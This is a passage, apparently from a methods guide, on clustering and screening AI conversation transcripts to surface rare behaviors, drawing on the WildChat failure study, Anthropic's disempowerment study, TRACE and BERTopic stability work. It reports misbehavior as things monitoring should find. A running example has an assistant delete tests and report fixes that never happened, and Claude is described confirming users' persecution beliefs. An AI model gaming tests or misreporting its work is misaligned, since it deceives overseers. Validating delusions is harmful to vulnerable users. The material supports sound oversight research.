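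Claude also attached any of 28 tags that applied, such as "false confidence", "repetition" or "user abandonment", and had to cite the turn and text and explain its reasoning for each one. Potts and Sudhof tuned the tagging for precision over recall, which means fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

The screen was a tag for a failed goal, which 29,640 conversations (17.6%) received. In 6,582 of these, the user or the assistant gave an overt sign of the failure, such as an explicit correction. The other 23,058 (78%) are the invisible failures.

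That figure is due in large part to how people used WildChat. In 63.5% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so a user who left after a bad answer could not have complained in the transcript. Among conversations with several turns, 54.7% of the failures were invisible.

To sort the failures, Potts and Sudhof wrote eight rules with the help of Claude Code, a programming assistant. They revised the rules until a small set of patterns covered most of the cases:

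| Pattern | The failure also has a tag for |
|---|---|
| The drift | Going off topic |
| The confidence trap | False confidence |
| The silent mismatch | Misunderstanding, implicit refusal or factual error |
| The death spiral | Repetition |
| The contradiction unravel | Self-contradiction |
| The walkaway | User abandonment |
| The partial recovery | Recovery, self-correction, or partial or full success |
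| The mystery failure | Nothing else |

A conversation can match several patterns, and drift is the most common one. Grouping by rules uses no $k$ or random seed, so the same tags always produce the same groups. A rule works as well for ten conversations as for ten thousand.

But the rules can only combine existing tags. A false repair would probably get the tags for a failed goal and false confidence, which puts it in the "confidence trap" pattern. That pattern also includes the paper's example of an assistant that named Baltimore as the US city with the most gun murders in 2019 and later gave a higher number of homicides for Chicago. The name fits both cases, but a reader of the list would not learn that the assistant deletes tests.

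The mystery failure is the third most common invisible pattern. Like HDBSCAN's noise points, it collects what the other categories don't describe, and Potts and Sudhof consider it a priority for further analysis. The printed rules may still leave some failures uncategorized. For example, a failure whose only other tag is for an ambiguous request doesn't seem to match any of the eight.

### How far to trust the failure labels

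Potts and Sudhof adjusted the tagging over three rounds against 60 conversations they had reviewed by hand, and then each read another 100 alongside Claude's analysis. They judged the labels to be high quality and found that Claude often noticed problems they had missed. However, it is easy to agree with an analysis when reading it alongside the conversation, and they don't report an agreement rate.

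A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-examined 1,044 of the failures. It confirmed 93% and found another 2% plausible. This is good evidence that the screen raises few false alarms, at least as judged by a related model. The check gives no estimate of how many failures the screen missed, because it covered only conversations the screen had flagged.

Finally, Potts and Sudhof relabeled 2,000 random conversations with Opus 4.6 and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The patterns appeared in similar proportions with Opus, but GPT-5.2 produced many more mystery failures because it assigned fewer tags. They attribute this to GPT-5.2 being worse at the task. Either way, the choice of labeling model affected how many failures got a descriptive category. Two models can also produce similar proportions while tagging different conversations. A sample of 2,000 contains only about 300 failures, so a pattern like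 the walkaway, at 5.9% of failures, would have fewer than 20 cases.

### Disempowerment in Claude.ai conversations

Anthropic's study of disempowerment combined a screen with clustering. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, asked how often a conversation with Claude could leave people with distorted beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or with actions that go against their values. They call these reality distortion, value judgment distortion and action distortion. They also looked for four circumstances that might make such harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI. The sample was 1,499,397 random Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, which the pipeline processed in four steps:

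1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations with little relevance to the question, such as purely technical ones. It kept 110,233, or 7.35%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on all seven concerns.
3. For each concern and severity level, Opus described what the user and the assistant had done.
4. The pipeline embedded the descriptions and clustered them with k-means, and a language model summarized each cluster.

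Severe reality distortion was the most common of the three severe forms, at 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,140. These conversations made up about 1% of what was left after the first step, and formed their own group after the second. K-means then only had to divide that group into kinds, with no centers taken up by programming questions.

The clusters distinguish behaviors that a general list of topics would be unlikely to separate. In one, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it wrote romantic messages word for word, with advice on how many hours to wait before sending them. The counts below combine the moderate and severe levels:

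| Concern | Conversations | Clusters | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 7,200 | 132 | 55 |
| Value judgment distortion | 7,883 | 141 | 56 |
| Action distortion | 13,172 | 235 | 56 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 539 | 8 | 67 |
| Attachment | 4,150 | 65 | 64 |
| Reliance and dependency | 3,850 | 70 | 55 |
| Vulnerability | 31,222 | 562 | 56 |

Average cluster size barely changes across categories, so the number of clusters apparently followed from the number of conversations. Vulnerability has four times as many clusters as reality distortion because it has four times as many conversations, and the higher count isn't evidence that vulnerability takes more varied forms. Clusters of 55 conversations are small enough to reveal quite narrow behaviors. K-means would have needed about 27,000 clusters to reach the same average size on the whole sample.

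Sharma and colleagues also used the clusters to estimate how common each mechanism was. Opus read the cluster descriptions, recorded which mechanisms each one mentioned, and weighted the answers by cluster size. By this measure, most reality distortion came from Claude agreeing too readily with the user, and fabricated information was rare. But a mechanism that appears in only a few conversations in each cluster would be missing from most descriptions, and this method would undercount it. So fabrication could be more common than the estimate.

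To test the screen, the researchers ran both it and the full ratings on 5,000 conversations with user feedback. The screen dropped 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on any concern. The miss rate on ordinary traffic may be higher, because the screen discarded 78% of the feedback conversations but 93% of the December sample. Cases that both models overlooked don't count as misses in this test.

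To check Opus's ratings, one person labeled 50 conversations on all seven concerns, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. The 96% figure is lenient, since a one-level error can move a conversation from "mild" to "moderate" and thus into the clusters. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings contain errors and that cluster summaries did not always reflect the conversations accurately.

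### What the question leaves out

A screen finds only what its question covers. Both studies would probably miss an assistant that often slipped into rhyme but did its job well, since one screened for failures and the other for harm to people's judgment. Sharma and colleagues also told their screen to drop conversations in which the user had malicious intent, so their clusters can't show how Claude treats such users.

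They did some open-ended exploration before they settled on the seven concerns. They gave a language model a general description of the subject and had it summarize feedback conversations, noting anything about power between user and AI. They clustered these summaries and used the result, along with their own reasoning, to decide what to rate. Clustering before screening restores some of the ability to find unexpected behavior, though here the search was already limited to empowerment.

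The rating for authority was meant to find users who treat Claude as a superior, but some of the flagged conversations showed the reverse, with users making Claude call them "Master" and act as their servant. This was the second most common kind of relationship in the authority clusters. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to imperfect classification, so a more accurate rating would have kept the behavior out of the clusters.

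A builder could let some such cases through by also clustering a random sample of the rejected transcripts. This would reveal common behaviors that the question failed to cover, but it would recover few rare ones. In the example with a million transcripts, the 100 missed cases are spread over about 990,000 rejected transcripts, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about one.

### Broader questions and several screens

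A broader question covers more behaviors but flags more transcripts. If a screen flags a fraction $q$ of the collection, it can't raise any behavior's share by more than a factor of $1/q$. Here is what that means for a behavior that occurs in 1 of 2,000 transcripts:

| Screen | Transcripts flagged | Share of the behavior | Common clusters needed, $d^2 = 0.5$ | Common clusters needed, $d^2 = 0.05$ |
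|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.05% | 53 | 683 |
| Any failed goal (WildChat) | 17.6% | 0.28% | 10 | 120 |
| Relevance to disempowerment (Claude.ai) | 7.35% | 0.68% | 4 | 50 |
| The narrow screen above | 1.04% | 3.8% | 1 | 9 |

The two middle rows use the studies' flag rates and optimistically assume that the screen catches every case. Even so, screening only for whether the assistant failed reduces the number of clusters more than fivefold, and it requires no idea of how the assistant might fail.

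The other option is to ask several narrow questions. This adds little cost if one model answers them all in a single reading, because processing the transcript is usually most of the expense. The builder then has to cluster each question's flagged transcripts separately, as Sharma and colleagues did with their seven concerns. If ten screens each wrongly flag a different 1% of the collection and the builder pools the results, false claims fall from 3.8% of the flagged transcripts back to about 0.4%.

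### Reading the noise points

HDBSCAN provides a kind of screen that doesn't require deciding in advance what to look for, because it labels whatever doesn't fit a cluster as noise. *A Dynamic Framework for Semantic Grouping of Common Data Elements* (2025) clusters standardized items from health research, with a minimum cluster size of 20, and lists examples of the noise points as possible anomalies or rare events.

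Clustering short texts often leaves far more noise points than anyone could read. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network whose members are all AI agents, HDBSCAN left 39.7% of the comments and 49.9% of the posts unassigned. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) reports that 57.7% of a collection of posts on X, or 692,334 texts, were unassigned. Even if every case of a rare behavior were among those texts, the behavior would be only 1.7 times as common there as in the full collection. Reading a sample of the noise would hardly help find it, so the builder would have to cluster the noise again or screen it.

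Both studies instead moved every noise point to the nearest cluster, which can distort the categories badly. In the study of X, topics about sexual solicitation made up 18.64% of the collection, but only 2.54% of the texts fell into that category when each was classified individually. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* argues that moving the noise changes the counts but not which kinds of text the study found, because a topic's label came from its most frequent texts and most distinctive terms. That holds for any kind of text that had a cluster before the noise was moved. A kind whose examples were all noise points would not have affected the labels, and the study derived its nine final categories from those labels alone.

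When classifying individual texts, the same study sensibly checks the rules for rare categories before those for generic ones, so a text that fits both counts toward the rare one. A pipeline that sorted repairs in this order would test for "reports a fix that didn't happen" before "fixes bugs in code". This helps only with rare categories that somebody has already noticed.

### Clustering again inside a large cluster

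If most of a collection ends up in one cluster, the builder can cluster that cluster's members again. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of social media posts about US immigration, a single pass of HDBSCAN put about 90% of the data in one cluster. HDBSCAN's tree contains smaller clusters in principle, but with millions of posts there were too many short-lived ones to use, so the researchers clustered in several rounds and merged the resulting topics by coherence. This broke up the huge topic but could not have revealed a rare one, because the minimum cluster size was at least 1,000 and `min_samples` was just as high.

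Clustering a second time can help with rare behavior if the pipeline also repeats the dimensionality reduction. In the toy collection, PCA left the honest repair B and the false repair C only 0.07 apart. Rerunning PCA on the three repairs alone removes the variance that came from the prose. The direction with the most variance then runs from the wordy repair A through B to C, and the outputs land at 0.71, 0 and −0.71. C is again as far from B as A is, so k-means could split off either A or C.

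Dividing a single large cluster also saves reading if the builder knows which one to divide. With the weak embedding, the 50 false repairs got their own cluster only when the whole collection of 10,000 transcripts was divided into 70. If they sit in a cluster with 2,000 honest repairs, dividing that cluster into 15 parts is enough to separate them. But if the builder doesn't know which of the five large clusters to divide, all five must be divided, which brings the total back to about 70. A language model could help choose which to divide first by reading a few hundred transcripts from each large cluster and counting how often the assistant's report doesn't match what it did. False repairs make up 2.4% of the right cluster, so a sample of 300 from it would contain about seven.

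## Re-running a clustering with one choice changed

A list of behavior categories usually comes from one run with one set of choices. To learn which categories depend on those choices, a builder can change one of them, rerun the pipeline and compare the results. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026) published a detailed check of this kind in *TRACE*. Their pipeline has the same main steps as Clio, but they applied it to papers on how software teams organize shared work, not to model behavior, in order to derive principles for research teams that work with AI.

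### How 2,139 actions became eight families

An "action" here is one thing that a paper reports or recommends a team do, such as checking that a new version fixes the problems found earlier. Claude models extracted 15,378 of them. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite kept an action only if two models agreed that a research team could do the same thing, that it could apply to work done partly by AI, and that it concerned work one party produces and another uses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then rewrote each remaining action as a plain sentence without tool names or software terms. The 2,139 actions that were left became families in five steps:

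1. An open embedding model, bge-base-en-v1.5, turned every sentence into an embedding.
2. K-means sorted the embeddings into 56 clusters, about one for every forty actions. The action closest to a cluster's center supplied its name.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the clusters into families five times. Each time it saw a random 80% of them in a random order.
4. For every two clusters, the researchers counted how often Opus had put them in the same family when it saw both. They merged groups of clusters as long as this share averaged at least half.
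5. They kept the families that held at least 2% of the actions and drew on at least ten papers.

They asked for five sorts because a single one is unreliable. Any two of Opus's sorts had an ARI of only 0.58 on average.

The clustering produced eight families. The largest by far, collaborative peer review, has 919 actions (43.0%), and the smallest, about sharing knowledge and training newcomers, has 84. Under the 2% rule, a practice with fewer than 43 actions could not form its own family. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite then used their own judgment to arrange the families under five principles, and split peer review among four of those principles.

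### Eight reruns and a chance baseline

The researchers kept the original families and clustered the actions again with one choice changed. They assigned each new cluster to the family that most of its actions came from, then counted the actions whose family stayed the same. For example, if a new cluster contained 30 actions from peer review and 10 from documentation, they assigned the whole cluster to peer review and counted only the 30 as keeping their family.

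| Choice changed | Actions that keep their family |
|---|---|
| 75 clusters instead of 56 | 72.7% |
| New random start for k-means (three runs) | 71.4–71.8% |
| 45 clusters instead of 56 | 70.5% |
| Ward's method instead of k-means | 68.7% |
| Embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 65.7% |
| Average linkage instead of k-means | 55.2% |
| Random allocation, for comparison | 43.0–43.6% |

The lowest possible score is about 43.0%, because peer review contains that share of the actions, and they would keep their family even if every new cluster went to peer review. To measure how much chance could add to this, Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite kept the sizes of the new clusters, distributed the actions among them at random 5,000 times and repeated the count each time. No random distribution reached the real score in any of the eight reruns.

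The families are clearly not random, but the researchers point out that this is a low standard. Re-running the clustering with a new random start gives a score only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The new starts are also the baseline for the other rows. Changing only the random start moves about 28% of the actions to another family, so the scores for 45 and 75 clusters show almost no effect of $k$ in this range. The score for 75 clusters even has a small built-in advantage, since smaller clusters tend to be more uniform, and a cluster for every single action would score 100%. Using the other embedding model lowered the score about six points more than a new start did, and average linkage lowered it about sixteen points more. However, each of these figures comes from a single run.

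### Stable families from unstable clusters

The 56 clusters were much less stable than the families. The ARI between the original clusters and those from the three new starts was 0.27–0.31.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a collection contains 40 outputs with code and 40 with prose. Half of the code is in Python and half in JavaScript, and half of each is short. Half of the prose is letters and half is essays, and half of each is formal. With four clusters, one run of k-means might separate Python from JavaScript and letters from essays. The next run might separate short code from long code and formal prose from casual prose. Of the 760 pairs of outputs that share a cluster in the first run, only 360 still do in the second, and the ARI is 0.31. But if a language model then merges each run's clusters into code and prose, the two runs have identical families.

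The clusters in TRACE were less tidy than this, since many actions changed family too. Still, the comparison suggests that the borders between fine clusters are much less reliable than those between broad families. This is a problem for anyone looking for rare behaviors, which get their own category only when the clusters are fine.

Entire families can also disappear without the overall score revealing it. The five smallest families hold 588 actions, or 27.5% of all actions. If all five had vanished and the three largest had survived intact, 72.5% of the actions would have kept their family, about the same share as in most of the reruns. This extreme case is unlikely, but Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite report only the total for each rerun, which can't rule it out.

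They do give separate figures for one other change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also sorted the 56 clusters and produced nine families, which the researchers arranged under the same five principles:

| Principle | Share of actions, Opus | Share of actions, Sonnet | Opus's actions that stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track records | 35.3% | 31.8% | 75% |
| Review against sources | 22.4% | 27.6% | 69% |
| Accept independently | 16.9% | 15.0% | 54% |
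| Control transitions | 12.4% | 10.6% | 38% |
| Evaluate corrections | 9.1% | 10.9% | 32% |

Smaller principles keep a smaller share of their actions. This is partly due to chance, because a random sort would also return a larger share of actions to a large group than to a small one. If we correct for chance as the ARI does, "track records" scores $(75 - 31.8)/(100 - 31.8)$, or 63%, and "evaluate corrections" scores only 24%.

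The last row also shows that a category can stay about the same size while its contents change. "Evaluate corrections" holds about a tenth of the actions in both versions, yet two-thirds of its original actions moved to other categories. If two runs each put 10% of transcripts in "Overstates its results", those may be largely different transcripts.

The researchers attribute the differences to actions that serve two principles at once. For instance, deciding whether to accept a change is both an act of acceptance and a control on what enters the project. Behavior categories have similar borderline cases, such as when an assistant reports a fix it never tested.

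The choice of texts made a larger difference than any of the reruns. When Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite dropped the three selection questions and formed new families from 15,346 actions, Opus produced 18 families instead of eight. Peer review shrank from 43.0% to 9.0% of the actions, though it was still the largest family. The eight reruns could not have revealed this because they all used the selected actions.

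As a last test, they derived the principles again with different models, steps and selection rules, and got 15 activities that fit under the same five principles. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they did the grouping themselves with the five principles already in mind.

### 1,140 runs of BERTopic

Many researchers who cluster texts use BERTopic, a software package that combines an embedding model, UMAP and HDBSCAN. It labels each cluster, or topic, with words that are frequent there and rare elsewhere. In *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, Compton (2025) ran BERTopic 1,140 times on two collections of sentences, with randomly chosen values for three settings: HDBSCAN's `min_cluster_size`, BERTopic's own minimum topic size, and UMAP's `n_neighbors`.

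The runs produced only 301 distinct results, and Compton infers from this that more runs bring diminishing returns. But he counts runs with the same number of unassigned sentences as one result, and he discarded every run with fewer than 20 topics, so his count probably underestimates the variation between runs.

Even so, the remaining runs on the larger collection differed a lot. The number of unassigned sentences ranged from about 42,000 to 62,000, and the twentieth-largest topic had between 117 and 1,421 sentences.

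Compton's main conclusion is that covering more sentences conflicts with keeping topics even in size. When he reduced the number of unassigned sentences, the newly assigned ones mostly went to topics that were already large. This would mean that tuning a pipeline for coverage also makes rare behaviors more likely to be absorbed into large topics.

His evidence for the conflict is mixed, however. He measures evenness by

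$$G = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of sentences in topic $i$. This is 0 if one topic has everything and approaches 1 if many topics have equal shares, although Compton describes high values as uneven. Read by the formula, his large collection supports the conclusion, since runs with more unassigned sentences had more even topics (a rank correlation of 0.57). In the small collection, the correlation was −0.55, which points the other way.

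Compton also compared the topic names with those from earlier runs and found no detectable relation between how well they matched and the number of unassigned sentences. This could mean that BERTopic finds the same topics whatever the settings. Compton is more worried that the names stay the same while the sentences behind them change, so that a reader wouldn't notice.

Finally, he says that k-means, unlike BERTopic, repeats its result once the user has set $k$, but the user must also fix the seed. In TRACE, three new starts with the same $k$ gave clusterings that had little in common with the original.

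### Focus groups: two measures of stability that disagree

In *A Reproducible Framework for Neural Topic Modeling in Focus Group Analysis*, Arfaoui, Hergli and colleagues (2025) varied BERTopic's settings on a small collection of 1,075 remarks about the HPV vaccine from ten focus groups in Tunisia. They tried all 27 combinations of three values each for `n_neighbors` (10, 15 and 30), `n_components` (5, 10 and 50) and `min_cluster_size` (5, 10 and 15).

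To measure stability, they drew 30 random samples of the remarks for each configuration and clustered every sample from scratch. Then they compared the samples two at a time, using the remarks that occurred in both. The minimum cluster size had the largest effect:

| Minimum cluster size | Topics | NMI between samples | ARI between samples | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34–55 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.11–0.16 | 0.39–0.43 |
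| 10 | 10–25 | 0.48–0.56 | not given | not given |
| 15 | 2–12 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.15–0.20 | 0.50–0.59 |

Across the 27 configurations, NMI and ARI had a correlation of −0.691, so a builder who wants the most stable categories would choose about 50 topics using one measure and a dozen or fewer using the other.

Arfaoui and colleagues explain that NMI rewards groupings that preserve the same information, while ARI falls whenever remarks near a border change sides, which matters most in small clusters. But chance probably accounts for much of the disagreement between the two measures. Two samples share only about 350 remarks. Sorting 350 remarks at random into 50 equal topics, twice, would give an NMI of about 0.5, compared with about 0.05 for ten topics. Real topics are uneven, which lowers these figures, but the high NMI of the fine groupings still comes partly from having so many topics. After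 allowing for chance, the coarse groupings look more stable, as they do by ARI. Even the best configurations were far from repeatable, with no ARI above 0.21.

Coarse groupings also scored higher on topic coherence. Arfaoui and colleagues rejected the most coherent configuration, which had two topics, as too coarse and used the second most coherent, which had seven.

In the first version of the same paper, eight days earlier, they had instead started from the configuration with 49 small topics, because it was among the most stable by NMI, and merged these into nine with Ward's method. The lists of nine and seven both include sources of information and the side effects of Covid vaccines. Only the list of nine includes "Personal experiences with cancer and social impact" and "Parental concerns about HPV vaccination", and only the list of seven includes a debate about public and private healthcare.

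The remarks about cancer were still in the data. They probably went into the largest of the seven topics, "General health knowledge and taboos", which holds 32% of all remarks. One of its printed examples is about a colleague's pain and strange symptoms. Three experts gave this topic an average of 1.67 out of 5 for coherence, so their review did reveal a problem with it. The review was less useful for judging the lists as a whole. Most topics on both lists scored at least 4, and asking experts whether a listed topic makes sense doesn't reveal which topics are missing.

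The smallest of the seven topics, on lost trust in institutions after the pandemic, has 1% of the remarks, or at most 16. The minimum cluster size was 15. A minimum of 20 would have removed the topic, although the experts found it coherent.

Some researchers build the number of topics they want into the rule for choosing settings. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, chose BERTopic settings for 17,053 quotations with a score that penalized unassigned quotations, a dominant largest topic, and having fewer than 8 or more than 80 topics. This is sensible if people have to read the result, but it means the researchers partly decide the number of topics, and the smallest themes are the most likely to be lost.

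### What counts as the same result

Reports of stability can look contradictory because they measure different things. In *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of posts about the damage QAnon does to relationships, three BERTopic runs with 50 topics agreed at an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.87. On the same 12,747 posts, a method that had a language model propose the topics reached 0.53, and LDA, an older method that infers topics from words that occur together, reached 0.14.

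The 0.87 is far above the ARI for the new starts in TRACE, although the number of clusters is similar. The posts may fall into clearer groups than short sentences about teamwork do. Noise points could also raise the score, because if every run leaves the same large set of posts unassigned, every pair in that set counts as agreement. Either way, a stability score from one collection doesn't reliably predict stability in another.

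*TriTopic* (2026) reports that BERTopic's NMI has a standard deviation of just 0.026 across three random seeds on standard test collections. The runs therefore score about equally well, but they may not find the same groups. In the invented collection of code and prose, both runs match the labels "code" and "prose" equally well, so the standard deviation of their NMI would be 0 even though the ARI between the two runs is 0.31.

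A third approach is to check whether the same topics return. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) clustered open-ended survey answers twice, once as written and once after cleaning the text, and compared the topics by their most important words. The overlap was 86.7%, which would be 26 of 30 topics. This comparison is close to what a reader of a category list wants to know, but as Compton's worry about names suggests, matching by words can miss changes in which answers each topic contains.

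### Embedding model against algorithm

The embedding model is the first thing to change when a builder has time for only a few reruns. In *TRACE* it mattered more than the number of clusters, the random start or the switch to Ward's method. Eklund and colleagues reached a similar view in 2023, but they scored settings against known newspaper categories, which can't show whether two settings find the same unknown categories.

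*Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings with human judgment instead of fixed labels. Experts arranged sets of 20 short statements about responsible AI, Danish welfare policy or the US government's uses of AI on a surface so that similar statements lay close together. The study then tested whether the experts' layouts and 32 embedding models agreed on which of two statements was closer to a third. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts agreed with one another at about 0.65 on the statements about responsible AI. The best embedding model's agreement with the experts was 0.27 lower. On the other two collections the gap was 0.16–0.18.

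The embedding model's errors resemble the problem with false repairs. One statement was a complaint that detailed central regulation leaves Danish municipalities too little freedom. Experts placed it nearer to a complaint about how long it takes to revise the Budget Law than to one about inequality, because the Budget Law is an example of central regulation. The model placed it nearer to the inequality complaint. It relied on wording and general subject matter, while the experts compared the underlying problems described in the statements.

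Rystrøm and colleagues also clustered the statements in each set and compared the clusters with those in the experts' layouts. Replacing Ward's method with k-means hardly changed the ranking of the embedding models (rank correlation 0.96). The choice between these algorithms therefore mattered much less than the choice of embedding model.

That conclusion doesn't extend to all algorithms. Ward's method and k-means both work by keeping the sum of squared distances small, so it isn't surprising that they agree. Average linkage uses a different criterion, and in TRACE, switching to it changed the families more than switching to another embedding model did. A ranking of embedding models can also stay the same while many individual clusters change.

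On the Danish statements, the experts' groupings agreed with one another at an ARI of only 0.33. No embedding model did better, but because the experts disagreed, there was no single human grouping for a model to match perfectly. On the US statements, the experts did no better than the best models.

The embedding model matters less in pipelines like RAILS, where a language model assigns the labels.

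### A check that a builder can run

All of these collections consist of human remarks, posts and policy statements, or of sentences about how people work. Whether clusters of model outputs would be more or less stable is an open question, although Anthropic has confirmed that two Clio runs on the same data differ. A builder can find out for a particular collection:

1. Save the reference run completely, including the text that went in, the settings, the seed, and the members and name of every category.
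2. Run it again about ten times with only the seed changed. The differences between these runs show how much variation to expect when nothing important has changed.
3. Go back to the reference settings and change one choice, such as the summary prompt, the embedding model, the dimensionality reduction, the number of clusters or the merging prompt. Repeat each change with several seeds.
4. For every category in the reference run, find the new category that contains most of its members. Note what share of the old members are in it, and what share of the new category they make up.
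5. Calculate the same two shares after randomly reassigning the outputs to the new categories, with the category sizes unchanged. Do this 1,000 times to get a chance baseline.
6. Check whether the name of the new category still mentions the behavior.

With five choices and three options for each, changing one choice at a time takes 11 settings, while trying every combination would take 243. But changing one at a time can miss interactions between choices. In the example with handwritten digits, HDBSCAN left most images unassigned after PCA and almost none after UMAP, so a builder who changed only the minimum cluster size could reach opposite conclusions depending on the reduction method.

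Step 4 needs both shares, as the 50 false repairs from the worked example show. Suppose the reference run used the weak embedding and 70 clusters, and the false repairs have a cluster to themselves. By the separation condition, the reruns would look roughly like this:

| Rerun | False repairs in the best-matching cluster | Their share of that cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clusters | 50 of 50 | 100% |
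| 50 clusters | 50 of 50 | 20% |
| 70 clusters, embedding only the user's request | about 7 of 50 | about 5% |
| 70 clusters, random allocation | 3 or 4 of 50 | 2–3% |

With 50 clusters, all the false repairs stay in one cluster, a far higher concentration than chance would produce. But they now make up a fifth of that cluster, which is mostly honest repairs, so its name would probably not mention them. A check that only compared the result with chance would count this category as recovered.

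The average over all categories would also hide the loss, because 99.5% of the 10,050 outputs would still be in the right place if every other category reappeared unchanged. The results are more useful as a table with one row per category and one column per rerun.

A category that disappears in some reruns can still describe a real behavior. The false repairs disappear at 50 clusters because they are few and the embedding barely captures them, but the assistant deleted those tests wherever k-means put the transcripts. Reading the 50 transcripts is better evidence of the deletions than any number of reruns. The reruns show how easily a slightly different pipeline would have missed the false repairs, and therefore how likely the reference run is to have missed something similar.

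A category that appears in every rerun may still be an artifact of something the reruns share, such as a summary prompt that requires a criticism of every conversation. Embedding models also have similar training, so they may all give topic more weight than behavior. In TRACE, peer review would have dominated any clustering of the selected actions, because the selection questions favored it. To detect such an artifact, a builder has to change what the reruns share, or read a random sample of the original transcripts and count how many show the behavior.
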